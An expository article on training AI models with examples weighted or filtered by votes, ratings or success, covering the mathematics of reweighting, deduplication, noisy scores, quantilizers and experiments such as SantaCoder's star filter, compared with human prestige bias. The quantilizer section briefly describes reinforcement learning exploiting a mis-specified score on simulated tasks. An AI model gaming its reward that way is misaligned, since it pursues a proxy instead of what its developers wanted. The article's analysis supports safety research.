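# Training AI systems on popular, highly rated or successful examples, compared with human prestige bias

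## What does it mean to weight training examples by popularity, ratings or success?

AI systems that write text, play games or control robots learn much of what they do by imitating recorded human behaviour. Developers rarely treat all of these records alike. They may keep only the web pages that forum users upvoted, favour the answers that raters preferred, or train only on the games of strong players. Esteem-weighted imitation is an umbrella term for training a model to imitate some examples more than others because of their popularity, their ratings or the success of whoever produced them. The esteem signal is the number used to select examples, such as a vote count or a chess rating. The demonstrator is the person or system whose behaviour the model learns to imitate.

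People also tend to copy those whom others respect, which researchers in cultural evolution call prestige bias. At first sight, this seems the same as weighting training examples by popularity, ratings or success. To judge how similar they are, we need to specify what it means for a machine to "imitate" some examples "more than others".

### Imitation as prediction

The simplest method of machine imitation is behavioural cloning. A developer records a demonstrator's actions and the situations in which they were taken, then trains a model to predict the action from the situation. For a self-driving car, the situation might be a camera image and the action a turn of the wheel. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes this as a reduction of imitation to ordinary supervised prediction. The learner receives no reward or quality score. The paper calls the demonstrator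 an "expert", but its definition covers any demonstrator, whether or not they act well.

Language models learn from text in the same way. A model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a document from the ones before it. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) treat the prompt plus every token so far as the situation and the next token as the action. Adding that token to the text produces the new situation. Next-token prediction is therefore a special case of behavioural cloning, and the demonstrators are the people who wrote the text.

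It is less clear whether this counts as imitation in the human sense. Hillier, Tan and Jiang (2024), in *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents*, cite the psychologist Michael Tomasello's distinction between emulation, which reproduces what an adult did, and true imitation, which also models the intent behind it. They raise the possibility that language-model training achieves only emulation. The mathematics doesn't settle the question, because it measures only how well the model's predictions match the record.

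Training consists of adjusting the model's parameters, θ, to make a number called the loss as small as possible. For a set of examples x, the plain loss is

loss(θ) = − Σ log p(x; θ)

where p(x; θ) is the probability that the model assigns to example x, and the sum runs over every example. For text, log p(x; θ) is itself a sum, with one term for each token given the tokens before it. An example that the model finds improbable adds a lot to the loss, so training pushes its probability up. Nothing in the formula refers to merit. A careful encyclopedia entry and a page of spam of the same length contribute on equal terms.

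The weighted loss adds one factor:

loss(θ) = − Σ w(x) log p(x; θ)

An example with w(x) = 2 counts double, and an example with w(x) = 0 has no effect. Only the ratios between weights affect which model has the lowest loss. Developers can multiply an example's loss by its weight or get the same sum by showing the example more often, so three passes over a document amount to a weight of 3.

### Three signals and three uses

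Esteem signals come from different kinds of evidence. Popularity is a by-product of what people do anyway, such as upvoting a post, starring a code repository or linking to a page. Ratings are judgements that a developer requests. A rater may score one output or choose the better of two, and records of such choices are called preference data. Developers often train a reward model on these judgements so that it can score examples no person has judged. Demonstrator success is a measured result, such as a player's game rating or the return, which is the total reward collected in one recorded episode. These signals can conflict, as when a popular post is wrong or a player with an ugly style wins.

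Any of them can enter training by filtering, weighting or conditioning. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, set the formulas for all three next to the plain objective. Filtering gives w(x) = 1 to documents whose average score passes a threshold and 0 to the rest. Weighting keeps every document and lets the weight rise with the score. One common version, reward-weighted regression, uses

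w(x) = exp(s(x)/β)

where s(x) is the score and β controls how steeply the weight climbs (Korbak and colleagues apply it to each sentence or line separately). Conditioning leaves the weights alone. The developer inserts a marker for "good" or "bad" into the training text, so that the model learns what follows each marker, and then supplies the "good" marker when the model is in use. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) applies the same filtering and exponential weighting to answers scored by a reward model, so the arithmetic carries over from web pages to chatbot replies.

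To see the differences, suppose a baking forum has four posts of equal length. The percentages below are each post's share of the total weight.

| Post | Author | Votes | Plain training | Filtering at 3 votes | Weighting, β = 3 | Marker for conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sourdough timings | Ana | 9 | 25% | 50% | 79.7% | high |
| Oven temperatures | Ben | 3 | 25% | 50% | 10.8% | high |
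| Question about rye | Chloe | 1 | 25% | 0% | 5.5% | low |
| Correction about yeast | Ana | 0 | 25% | 0% | 4.0% | low |

The filter treats a post with nine votes the same as one with three, and it removes whatever the model might have learned about rye. If the total amount of training is fixed, the model also trains on each of the two remaining posts twice as often as before. Korbak and colleagues keep the total fixed in this way, by making repeated passes over the documents that remain.

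The weights rank the posts in the same order as their votes, but the size of each weight depends heavily on β. One post has four fifths of the weight at β = 3 but only 41.6% at β = 10, and all four posts' shares approach 25% as β grows further. We can't tell from the votes which β is right.

Conditioning leaves each post's share at 25%. The model still learns from the question about rye and the correction about yeast, but it learns them as examples of low-scoring text.

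If a developer publishes only a filtered corpus, people who use it later can't choose the other two options. OpenWebText2 is an open successor to WebText, the corpus OpenAI built for GPT-2 from links with a Reddit score of at least 3. It also comes in a raw version with the Reddit records attached, so its users still have those options.

### What the esteem attaches to

Each forum vote is for a single post. A developer could instead add up the votes by author, which gives Ana 9, Ben 3 and Chloe 1, and weight each post by its author's total. Ana's correction about yeast, which got no votes, would then have a weight of 9, or 41% of the total. Or the developer could include the whole forum because of the site's reputation, judged by how many other sites link to it. All four posts would then have equal weight.

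Practical pipelines often blur these levels. Reddit users vote on a submission, which includes a link, a title and a discussion, but WebText kept the text of the linked page. Some of those votes may have been for a funny title. Measures of success have the same ambiguity. Selecting games by player rating includes a champion's worst games, while selecting by return, which is measured for each episode, includes a weak player's lucky results.

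### Repetition is already a weight

Training on an unfiltered corpus already weights texts by how often they occur. If a text occurs c times, the plain loss contains c copies of the same term, which is the same as giving the text a weight of w(x) = c. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found a 61-word sentence that occurred more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used web corpus. Plain training on C4 gives that sentence more than 60,000 times the weight of a sentence that occurs once.

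Deduplication removes the extra weight that a text gets from being copied. The usual procedure groups near-identical documents and keeps one from each group, so a text that thousands of sites reposted counts the same as one that was never reposted. Lee and colleagues reported that models trained on deduplicated data emitted memorised text ten times less often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy.

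Extra copies of a text also affect a model's output more than in proportion to their weight. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) found that the rate at which models regenerated training sequences rose faster than the number of copies. A survey, *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), reports that models generated a sequence with 10 copies about 1,000 times more often, on average, than a sequence with one. These figures concern verbatim copying and do not establish that a widespread opinion or style, which thousands of writers express in different words, would be amplified in the same way.

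How often a text appears in a web crawl only partly reflects how much people value it. *LLM360 K2* (2025) lists several reasons for the repetition. Users repost well-regarded articles, but site templates also recur millions of times, and the crawler visits the same page on different dates. Of these, only reposting involves someone choosing to copy a text for its merits.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) studied duplication in *FineWeb2*, a web corpus covering more than 1,000 languages. They recorded the size of each cluster of duplicates and checked what share of the documents their quality filters later removed. In French and most of the other languages they checked, the filters removed an above-average share of both the documents with no duplicates and the most heavily duplicated ones, and the lowest share of those in between. The filters are crude rules about such things as repeated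 words and punctuation, so they capture only a narrow sense of quality, but the pattern agreed closely with the results when the team trained models on documents from clusters of different sizes.

In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) tested whether duplicate counts help select documents, separately from whether training on the copies helps. They cut one large filtered web corpus down to 138 billion tokens in several ways and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each version. Random sampling, which favours documents with many duplicates but leaves few actual copies, gave an average score of 44.4 across 22 tasks. Removing all duplicates before sampling lowered the score to 41.7, and keeping whole groups of duplicates together gave the lowest score, 34.1. Keeping one copy of each document that had at least seven duplicates gave 45.8, even though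 this discarded over 96% of the documents. In that corpus, a high duplicate count was a good reason to include a document but a poor reason to train on it many times. The corpus had already been through an aggressive quality filter, which would have removed much of the boilerplate, so the result may not hold for a raw crawl.

Many developers now deduplicate first and then put some of the weight back on purpose:

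- *K2-V2* (2025) gives web documents a weight of 3 if they have 2 to 5 duplicates, rising in steps to 10 for those with more than 1,000. Its stated reason for using steps is that duplication is only an indirect indicator of quality.
- Penedo and colleagues object that such a scale gives most to the copies they found to be worst. They assign the weight of 10 to whichever cluster size loses the fewest documents to the filters, and a weight of 1 to any size that loses more than average.
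- *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, stores weights that rise in proportion to cluster size, with a cap on very large clusters because they tend to be spam or boilerplate.
- *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) records the count and treats it as one quality signal among many.

### Human counterparts

Research on cultural evolution, which studies how ideas and habits pass from person to person, uses the word "bias" for selective copying, without implying a mistake. *Trusting the experts* defines it as a systematic departure from choosing at random whom to learn from.

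Prestige bias is the tendency to copy people whom others copy, attend to or defer to. Its closest counterpart in AI training is selecting examples by the popularity of their author or site. *Formalising prestige bias* (Nakata, Masumi and Toya, 2024) distinguishes cues that belong to the person being copied, such as a job title, from cues in how others behave towards that person. Votes, links and follower counts are the second kind. Votes on a single post match prestige bias less well, because they are not necessarily evidence about its author.

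Success bias is the tendency to copy people who visibly achieve good results. The equivalent in AI is training on data from highly rated players or on episodes with high returns. *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige* treats prestige as an indirect cue to success, useful to a learner who cannot see the results.

Conformity is the tendency to copy what most people do, and its nearest equivalent in training is repetition in the corpus, though the match is loose. In *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals?*, Morgan, Acerbi and van Leeuwen (2019) reserve the term "conformist transmission" for disproportionate copying, where a newcomer has more than a 70% chance of doing something that 70% of the group does. A model that reproduced each view exactly as often as it occurs in the corpus would not qualify. In an example from the same paper, two people perform behaviour A 25 times each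 and three people perform behaviour B 10 times each, so most people do B, but an observer sees A 50 times and B only 30. Plain training on text counts instances, so a few prolific writers can outweigh a larger number who write less. Deduplication does not fix this, because it merges identical texts, not different texts by the same writer.

Ratings don't obviously correspond to any of these biases. Hillier and colleagues compare learning from human feedback with education, where a teacher judges the pupil's work.

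Selection raises the share of the chosen examples, but none of this settles what else it does to a model. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a pipeline that samples groups of web documents more or less often according to signals of their value. In its corpus, health replaced arts and entertainment as the largest subject. Selecting by votes may also change the mix of opinions, manners and loyalties. It remains unclear which values come with the examples that people upvote, rate highly or see succeed.

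The other open question is whether the resemblance to human prestige bias is more than superficial. A person who copies a respected neighbour does so because they have noticed that others respect that neighbour. When developers filter or weight data, they fix w(x) before training begins, and the model receives the favoured text with no sign of who admired it or why.

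## What does a model learn when some examples count for more than others?

Weighting the examples has the same effect on an ideal model as changing the dataset. Let p(x), without θ, be the share of the original data that example x makes up, and let E[w] be the average weight across those data. Minimising the weighted loss is then equivalent to minimising the plain loss on a new dataset in which example x has the share

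q(x) = p(x)w(x) / E[w]

Dividing by E[w] makes the new shares add up to 1. The plain loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the shares in its training data, so a model with enough capacity and data will reproduce q instead of p. An example's relative weight is q(x)/p(x), which equals w(x)/E[w]. An example with a relative weight of 2 makes up twice as large a share of the new dataset as it did of the old one.

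### Traits that come with the score

Developers choose weights with some idea of quality in mind, but every example has other traits too. Let f(x) be any trait expressed as a number, such as a post's length, or 1 if the post is hostile and 0 if it isn't. The average of f in the new dataset is E[wf]/E[w]. Subtracting the old average gives

change in the average of f = E[wf]/E[w] − E[f] = Cov(w, f)/E[w]

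The covariance, Cov(w, f) = E[wf] − E[w]E[f], is positive when examples with more of the trait tend to have larger weights. Any such trait becomes more common, whether or not the developer intended or measured it.

For example, suppose 200 of a forum's 1,000 posts are hostile. A vote threshold passes 15% of the hostile posts and 10% of the others, which leaves 30 hostile posts and 80 others. The hostile share rises from 20% to 27.3%. In the formula, E[w] is 0.11 and E[wf] is 0.03, so the covariance is 0.03 − 0.11 × 0.2 = 0.008. Dividing this by 0.11 gives the rise of 7.3 percentage points. A developer who only counted hostile posts would see a fall from 200 to 30 and might conclude that the filter had made the data less hostile.

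Evolutionary biologists use the same expression. Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, wrote the change in a gene's frequency over one generation as its covariance with reproductive success, divided by average success. He offered the equation as part of a mathematical treatment of "selection in general", and it fits here if we treat a post's weight as its number of offspring in the new dataset. The full Price equation has another term. With the weights scaled so that their average is 1, Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes it as

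change in the average of f = Cov(w, f) + E[wΔf]

where Δf is the change in each item's own trait as it passes to the next generation. *Price's equation made clear* calls the covariance term selection and groups everything else under transmission. A post's text stays the same when a developer selects it, so the transmission term is zero for a dataset. (Frank applies the equation to competing settings of a model's parameters, whereas here the population consists of training examples.)

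A positive covariance can arise even if voters don't like hostility, because they may simply read more about politics. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 posts are about politics and 160 of those are hostile, compared with 40 of the 600 posts on other subjects. If 17% of political posts and 7% of the rest pass the filter, regardless of tone, the expected result is again 30 hostile posts and 80 others. In that case, the developer can keep the hostile share at 20% by selecting the top 11% of posts on each subject. If voters reward hostility itself, ranking posts within each subject won't remove the effect.

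The cause also matters to anyone who prompts the model. A language model predicts text from its context, so the relevant covariance is the one among examples that share that context. In the politics case it is zero, since 40% of political posts were hostile both before and after the filter. When asked for a political post, an ideal model trained on the filtered posts would be no more hostile than one trained on the whole forum. But it would write about politics more often when the prompt left the subject open, because political posts grew from 40% to 62% of the data.

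### Comparing the ways to select

A filter that keeps the top tenth of examples gives each of them a relative weight of 10 and everything else a weight of 0. Exponential weights, w(x) = exp(s(x)/β), come from a more explicit compromise. The developer wants a high average score but doesn't want to move too far from the original data. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over the new dataset. It is zero when q and p are identical and positive otherwise. The developer then looks for the q that maximises

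E_q[s] − β KL(q‖p)

where E_q means the average over q. The answer is

q*(x) = p(x) exp(s(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(s/β) over the original data. The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a recent version. Substituting q* into the objective turns it into β log Z − β KL(q‖q*). The first part doesn't depend on q, and the KL divergence can't be negative, so the best choice is q = q*.

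Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, usually maximises this same objective, with the starting model as p. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the result as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the exponentiated score as the evidence. They point out that without the KL penalty, the ideal model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring text. Even if the scores were perfect, that would be a bad language model, because it would always produce the same text.

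Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, derived exponential weights for training simulated robots on recorded actions. They subtract the return expected in each situation from the actual return, so that an action doesn't gain weight just because it happened in an easy situation. Ranking forum posts within their subject serves a similar purpose. Peng and colleagues also cap the weights, because very large ones can disrupt training.

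Best-of-n selection draws n outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. A developer can then train on the winners. For an output x to win, one of the n draws must be x and the other n − 1 must all score lower. If F(x) is the share of outputs that score below x, and there are no ties, the relative weight is

n F(x)ⁿ⁻¹

This depends only on an output's rank. Doubling the winner's score wouldn't change its weight.

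The table compares the three rules when scores follow a normal distribution. It gives scores in standard deviations from the average, and β is set so that the exponential weights have the same KL divergence as the filter.

| Rule | Relative weight of a median example | Relative weight of an example at +3 | Average score after selection | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% filter | 0 | 10 | 1.75 | 2.30 |
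| Exponential weights, β = 0.47 | 0.1 | 62.5 | 2.15 | 2.30 |
| Best of 10 | 0.02 | 9.9 | 1.54 | 1.40 |

Exponential weights achieve the highest average score for a given KL divergence, but they do so by giving a few extreme examples very large weights. A developer who worries about those examples could instead limit the relative weight of each example. The forum post *When to use quantilization* explains that the top-fraction filter gives the highest average score under that kind of limit. The best rule therefore depends on which constraint the developer chooses.

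The KL figure for best-of-n comes from the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which many papers have treated as exact. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) notes that later proofs showed it is only an upper bound. The difference matters when a prompt has few possible answers. With four equally likely answers, the divergence can't exceed log 4, or 1.39, under any selection method, but the formula gives 3.6 for n = 100. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the gap between the formula and the true divergence can grow without limit.

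*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* also connects best-of-n to exponential weights. Its method draws n outputs and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(s/β). As n grows, the distribution of the chosen outputs approaches q*, and the remaining KL divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Ordinary best-of-n doesn't have this guarantee, and in a small example with three possible outputs, it fell short of the best trade-off between score and divergence until n reached about 50.

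Conditioning fits the same algebra through Bayes' rule. If the developer marks some examples as "good", the distribution of examples with that marker is

p(x | good) = p(x) P(good | x) / P(good)

This is the formula for q again, with P(good | x) as the weight. An ideal model that learned from the markers and was then asked for "good" text would produce the same mixture as a model trained on a filtered dataset, and text marked good by luck would count as much as text marked good on merit. If the forum's developer marked the 110 passing posts instead of deleting the other 890, asking for "good" posts would still give 27.3% hostile ones.

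### When the score is noisy

Votes and ratings measure quality imperfectly. Suppose each score is the sum of quality and noise, which are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance. By symmetry, noise accounts for half of a high score on average, so a post with a score of 4 has an expected quality of 2.

The top 10% of posts by score would have an average score 2.48 standard deviations of quality above the forum's average, but their average quality would be only 1.24 above it. Half of their apparent advantage is therefore noise, and a stricter threshold doesn't change that fraction. Selecting the top 10% by quality, if that were possible, would give an average quality of 1.75. If new voters scored the posts selected by score, their average score would fall halfway back to the forum's average, an effect called regression to the mean.

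The share of a high score's advantage that reflects real quality equals the variance of quality divided by the total variance of the score. Averaging four independent ratings cuts the noise variance to a quarter, which raises this share from 50% to 80%. Forum votes may help less, because later voters can see earlier votes, so their errors are not independent.

*The Price Equation Program* similarly splits the gain from selection in biology into a part due to inherited genes and a part due to the environment, which the next generation doesn't receive. Whether a model learns the noise in a score depends on where the noise came from. If a post did well because it appeared at a busy hour, that leaves no trace in the text, so the model can't learn it and the only effect is weaker selection. If the post did well because its author sounded confident while being wrong, the model learns the confidence,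 because it is in the text and covaries with the weight.

Stricter selection still improves average quality when the noise is normally distributed, but with other kinds of noise it can undo the gain from looser selection. Suppose ten of 1,000 posts go viral for reasons unrelated to their quality, and this boost outweighs every other difference between posts. Votes otherwise reflect quality exactly. The top 10% then contains the ten viral posts and the 90 best of the rest, with an average quality of 1.62 standard deviations above the mean. The top 1% contains only the viral posts, whose expected quality is no better than average.

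Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a very large sum, it is usually because one of them is extreme. If the noise is heavy-tailed (technically, in a slightly stronger sense) and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected quality of the examples that pass returns to the average of the unselected data as the threshold rises. If the noise has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, expected quality instead grows indefinitely.

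If scores are heavy-tailed, exponential weighting breaks down because the average of exp(s/β) is infinite for every β, so q* doesn't exist. In a finite dataset, the same problem appears as one or two examples getting almost all the weight. With β = 10, a post with 900 votes would count about ten trillion times as much as a post with 600. Taking the logarithm of the votes first, or capping the weights, avoids this.

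To test how far the theorem applies to actual scores, Kwa and colleagues generated 16,000 short texts with a chatbot and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The scores were approximately normal. Results on random strings of tokens were less clear but still compatible with light tails. These findings suggest that errors in such reward models may be light-tailed, but the team didn't examine votes, stars or links, where a few items can collect a very large share of the total.

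Both results also assume that the noise is independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate this assumption. They describe a case in which the judges are perfectly accurate about very good and very bad outputs but erratic about middling ones. Although the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, as the threshold rises, nearly all the outputs that pass are middling ones that the judges overrated. A developer therefore needs to know more about a score than that it is right on average.

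### A bound on harm

In *Quantilizers* (2016), a paper about AI systems whose goals are not specified correctly, Jessica Taylor showed how much selection can increase a harmful behaviour that is rare among the demonstrators. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by score and picks at random from the top fraction q (a number here, not the distribution q(x)). Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a version that ranks demonstrations by score and uses behavioural cloning to imitate only the top fraction.

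Because of the relative weights, no action becomes more than 1/q times as probable as before. If harm is never negative, expected harm also rises by a factor of at most 1/q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary by the research institute where Taylor worked, gives factors of 10 for the top 10% and 100 for the top 1%.

Suppose trusted drivers cause a serious accident in one of every 10,000 recorded trips. An exact imitator of the fastest 10% of trips would cause an accident in at most one of every 1,000, and it would reach that limit only if every recorded accident happened on one of those fast trips. The limit holds even if the score is a poor measure of what the developer wants. It is of little use for common harms, though. In the forum, where 11% of posts pass and 20% of all posts are hostile, the limit on the hostile share of passing posts is 182%, which rules nothing out.

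Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, because its relative weight never exceeds n. Exponential weights have no such guarantee unless the developer caps them or the scores have a known maximum.

Several assumptions support the bound:

- The original distribution must be safe enough to begin with. Multiplying a high accident rate by ten is no protection.
- Unmeasured benefits must not be able to hide unmeasured harms. If a few very helpful actions offset some very damaging ones, the average harm in the demonstrations looks low, and a filter may discard the helpful actions. Carey shows that the guarantee survives if there is a known limit on the unmeasured benefits, with an adjustment for that limit, but fails if there is none.
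- The selection must apply to the whole course of action. Keeping the top 10% of complete trips makes any one trip at most ten times as likely. Choosing a top-10% action at each of three steps can make a particular sequence 1,000 times as likely. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.
- The trained system must actually reproduce the selected distribution.

Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks, each with a score that differed from what the designer really wanted. In one, a hopping robot was scored on how far it leaned forward, while the real goal was to stay up and move forward. Reinforcement learning exploited the score in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better than it on the real goal. Only the strictest filter on the hopping task clearly beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations, and on the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat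 worse than imitation. The theoretical guarantee applied only to one of those two, a pinball game, and it limits how much selection can hurt without ensuring that selection helps.

### From the selected data to the trained model

Carey gives two reasons why a trained quantilizer may not meet its guarantee. The developer has only a sample of the demonstrators' behaviour, and the model only approximates the selected part of that sample. Selection makes both problems worse because it leaves fewer examples to learn from. Statisticians measure this reduction with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². For the baking forum with β = 3, the four posts are equivalent to about one and a half equally weighted posts.

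No set of weights can add a text that was missing from the original data, because if p(x) is zero, q(x) is zero too. But language models constantly write sentences that appear nowhere in their training data, in reply to prompts that don't appear there either. The covariance formula gives the exact hostile share of the selected posts, but we can't use it to predict how a model trained on them will answer a new question about yeast, and more data would not fully solve this problem. The model might learn that hostility belongs in arguments about politics, or that it is how people on this forum talk. Both lessons could fit the same 110 posts, so someone has to test the model to find out which one it learned.

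## Do popular text and code make better training data?

OpenAI built WebText in 2019 to train GPT-2. Many pages in a general web crawl were of little use, and paying people to sort them would have cost too much, so the company used pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score (roughly upvotes minus downvotes) of at least 3. Each post starts with one vote from its author, so two more were enough. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText alone, so we can't tell from the model's success how much the vote threshold contributed.

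GPT-3, which followed in 2020, needed far more text than Reddit's links could supply. OpenAI turned to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and filtered it with a quality classifier, a small model trained to tell chosen reference texts, including WebText, from random web pages. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, estimates that OpenAI discarded about 98.7% of the data. Most of the remaining pages had no Reddit votes and passed the filter because they resembled pages that did.

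Links also influence which pages Common Crawl collects. The archive can't collect every page, so it collects more from sites that rank high in harmonic centrality, which measures how few links it takes to reach a site from other sites. Stefan Baack describes this in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024), a report for Mozilla. Common Crawl data therefore favors popular sites even when developers call it unfiltered.

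### What a vote count measures

The number of votes an item gets depends on how many people see it, what they think of it and how earlier visitors voted. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) isolated the effect of earlier votes in *Social Influence Bias*. They gave randomly chosen comments on a news discussion site a single upvote as soon as they appeared. The next reader was 32% more likely to upvote these comments than untreated ones, and their final scores were 25% higher on average. A random first downvote had no lasting effect, because later readers tended to correct it.

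Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) studied the same process over a whole market in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. About 14,000 people visited a website with 48 unfamiliar songs. Some chose songs without seeing what others had chosen. The rest were split into eight groups and could see how often their own group had downloaded each song. Downloads were more unequal in these groups than among the independent listeners, and the most popular songs differed from group to group. The songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did badly and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but the others could end up at almost any rank.

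These results suggest that a vote threshold can separate very good items from very bad ones but is unreliable for those in between. They also suggest caution about exponential weights, because herding exaggerates the gap between a modest success and a hit. However, much of this error is random, so it makes selection less effective without training the model toward a particular flaw.

Fraud is different because it can favour particular content. Users of GitHub, a code-sharing site, can star any repository (a project's collection of files), and some owners buy stars from fake accounts. *4.5 Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) identifies suspected fake stars by abnormal starring patterns. Most of them promoted short-lived repositories that contained malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. A filter that counted those stars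 would raise the share of malicious code in the training data.

A low count of votes or stars is even harder to interpret than a high one. An item may have no votes because readers disliked it or because nobody found it. More than 40% of the files in the code collection used for SantaCoder, a small programming model, came from repositories with no stars.

### Filtering by stars and links

*SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes one of the clearest tests of a direct popularity filter. The team trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on Python, Java and JavaScript files, changing only the filter and keeping the number of training steps the same. The stars filter kept files from repositories with at least 5 stars. The team expected it to help because other developers had already used stars as an indicator of quality.

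The team measured fill-in-the-middle accuracy by hiding one line of a working function and counting how often the model reproduced it exactly. The table gives the accuracy for each filter, along with the share of the data the filter removed.

| Additional filter | Data removed | Java | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| At least 5 stars | 69% | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
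| Moderate share of comments | 20% | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Stricter removal of near-duplicates | 20% | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Enough characters per token | 5% | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

The stars filter gave the lowest score for Java and Python and tied for the lowest for JavaScript. It also lowered the success rate by 3 to 6 percentage points in all three languages when the models had to write whole functions from descriptions, with 100 attempts per problem. The best result in the table came from a crude check that removes files the tokenizer breaks into unusually many pieces. Such files are often of poor quality.

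The stars filter also removed the most data, which alone could explain the result. Every model trained on 118 billion tokens, so the model with the smallest dataset had to repeat its files most often. Ben Allal and colleagues reply that this model's score on the function-writing test fell behind early in training. They conclude that losing data can't fully explain the result and that the starred files were also worse training data.

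The timing counts against repetition as the explanation, because repeated files can't hurt a model's performance much before it has trained on them once. But it doesn't show that starred code is badly written, because the filter may have removed useful variety, such as homework solutions and small scripts that resemble the short functions in the tests. People also give stars to whole repositories, and for reasons other than the code, such as a useful application or good documentation. Training on a random sample with as many files as the starred set would separate the effect of size from that of selection. Bought stars probably don't explain the result, because He and colleagues found that the trade in them surged in 2024, after the SantaCoder team had collected its data.

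Selecting web text by links worked no better in one experiment than selecting code by stars. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built a standard testbed in which researchers change the dataset but keep the training method fixed. One filter they tried uses PageRank, the method behind Google's early search rankings, which scores a site highly if many other sites link to it, especially if those sites also score highly.

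The team started from web pages that had passed basic filters for spam and repetition. A model trained on pages from the top 20% by PageRank averaged 26.1 across 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. A model trained without the PageRank filter averaged 27.5. The team also divided the pages into five groups by PageRank and trained a model on each. These models averaged between 26.1 and 27.3, compared with 27.8 for a model trained on a random sample of all the pages.

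None of the groups beat the random sample, though the top groups should have if well-linked sites had better text. This suggests that PageRank is a weak indicator of a page's usefulness for training and that any narrow band of sites loses some variety. However, the differences are small, and Li and colleagues say they couldn't properly measure how much scores vary between repeated runs. They also used PageRank scores for whole sites, so the experiment didn't test whether popular individual pages make better training data. And since Common Crawl uses links to decide what to collect, the least connected sites may already have been scarce in the data.

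### Upvoted text as a model of style

Developers can also use votes indirectly, by training a classifier to recognise writing that resembles upvoted texts and then applying it to pages that have no votes. The upvoted texts themselves may never appear in the training corpus. The classifier can pick out good pages that nobody found, but it adds another source of error, because it may learn features of popular text that have nothing to do with why people liked it.

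Li and colleagues trained such classifiers with fastText, a simple program that looks at single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Each classifier saw 200,000 reference texts and 200,000 random web pages. The team kept the 10% of pages that the classifier scored highest, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens of them. Changing the reference texts had a large effect:

| Reference texts for the classifier | Average score |
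|---|---|
| Instruction data and upvoted answers | 41.0 |
| No classifier | 38.3 |
| Mixture like GPT-3's (Reddit-linked pages, Wikipedia and books) | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| Reddit-linked pages (OpenWebText2) | 34.7 |

The score without a classifier comes from a separate comparison in the same paper, which used the same model size and training settings. Reddit-linked pages, Wikipedia and the GPT-3 mixture all led to worse models than the basic rules alone. Only the first set of references led to a better one.

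Half of that winning set came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with model-written responses. The other half came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The team paired each question with its highest-voted answer and kept the pair only if the answer scored at least 5 and the question had at least three comments. If answers tied, they chose the longer one.

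The improvement may be due to the format of the examples rather than the votes. In both halves of the set, someone asks for something and gets a direct, explanatory reply, and many of the test questions have a similar format. To find out what the votes added, we would need a second classifier trained on ELI5 answers chosen at random or from those with the lowest scores. Votes within one forum may still be more informative than votes across Reddit, because they compare answers to the same question, which removes the effect of the topic's popularity.

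A classifier trained on Reddit-linked pages can also do more damage the more strictly a developer applies it. Gao used one to filter Common Crawl at six levels of strictness, following GPT-3's method. The method draws a random threshold for each page, which means that a page with classifier score s, between 0 and 1, stays with probability

(2 − s)^(−α)

where α controls the strictness. At Gao's strictest setting, α = 8, a page with a score of 1 always stays, a page with 0.5 stays about 4% of the time and a page with 0 about 0.4% of the time. The random draw lets in some unusual pages that a fixed threshold would reject.

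Gao trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each dataset, and kept every dataset at 40 GB by drawing on more raw pages when the filter was stricter. The filters discarded between 41% and 93% of pages, and GPT-3's filter was stricter than any of them. As the filter became stricter, average accuracy over 13 tasks rose and then fell, and for almost every task the strictest filter was not the best one.

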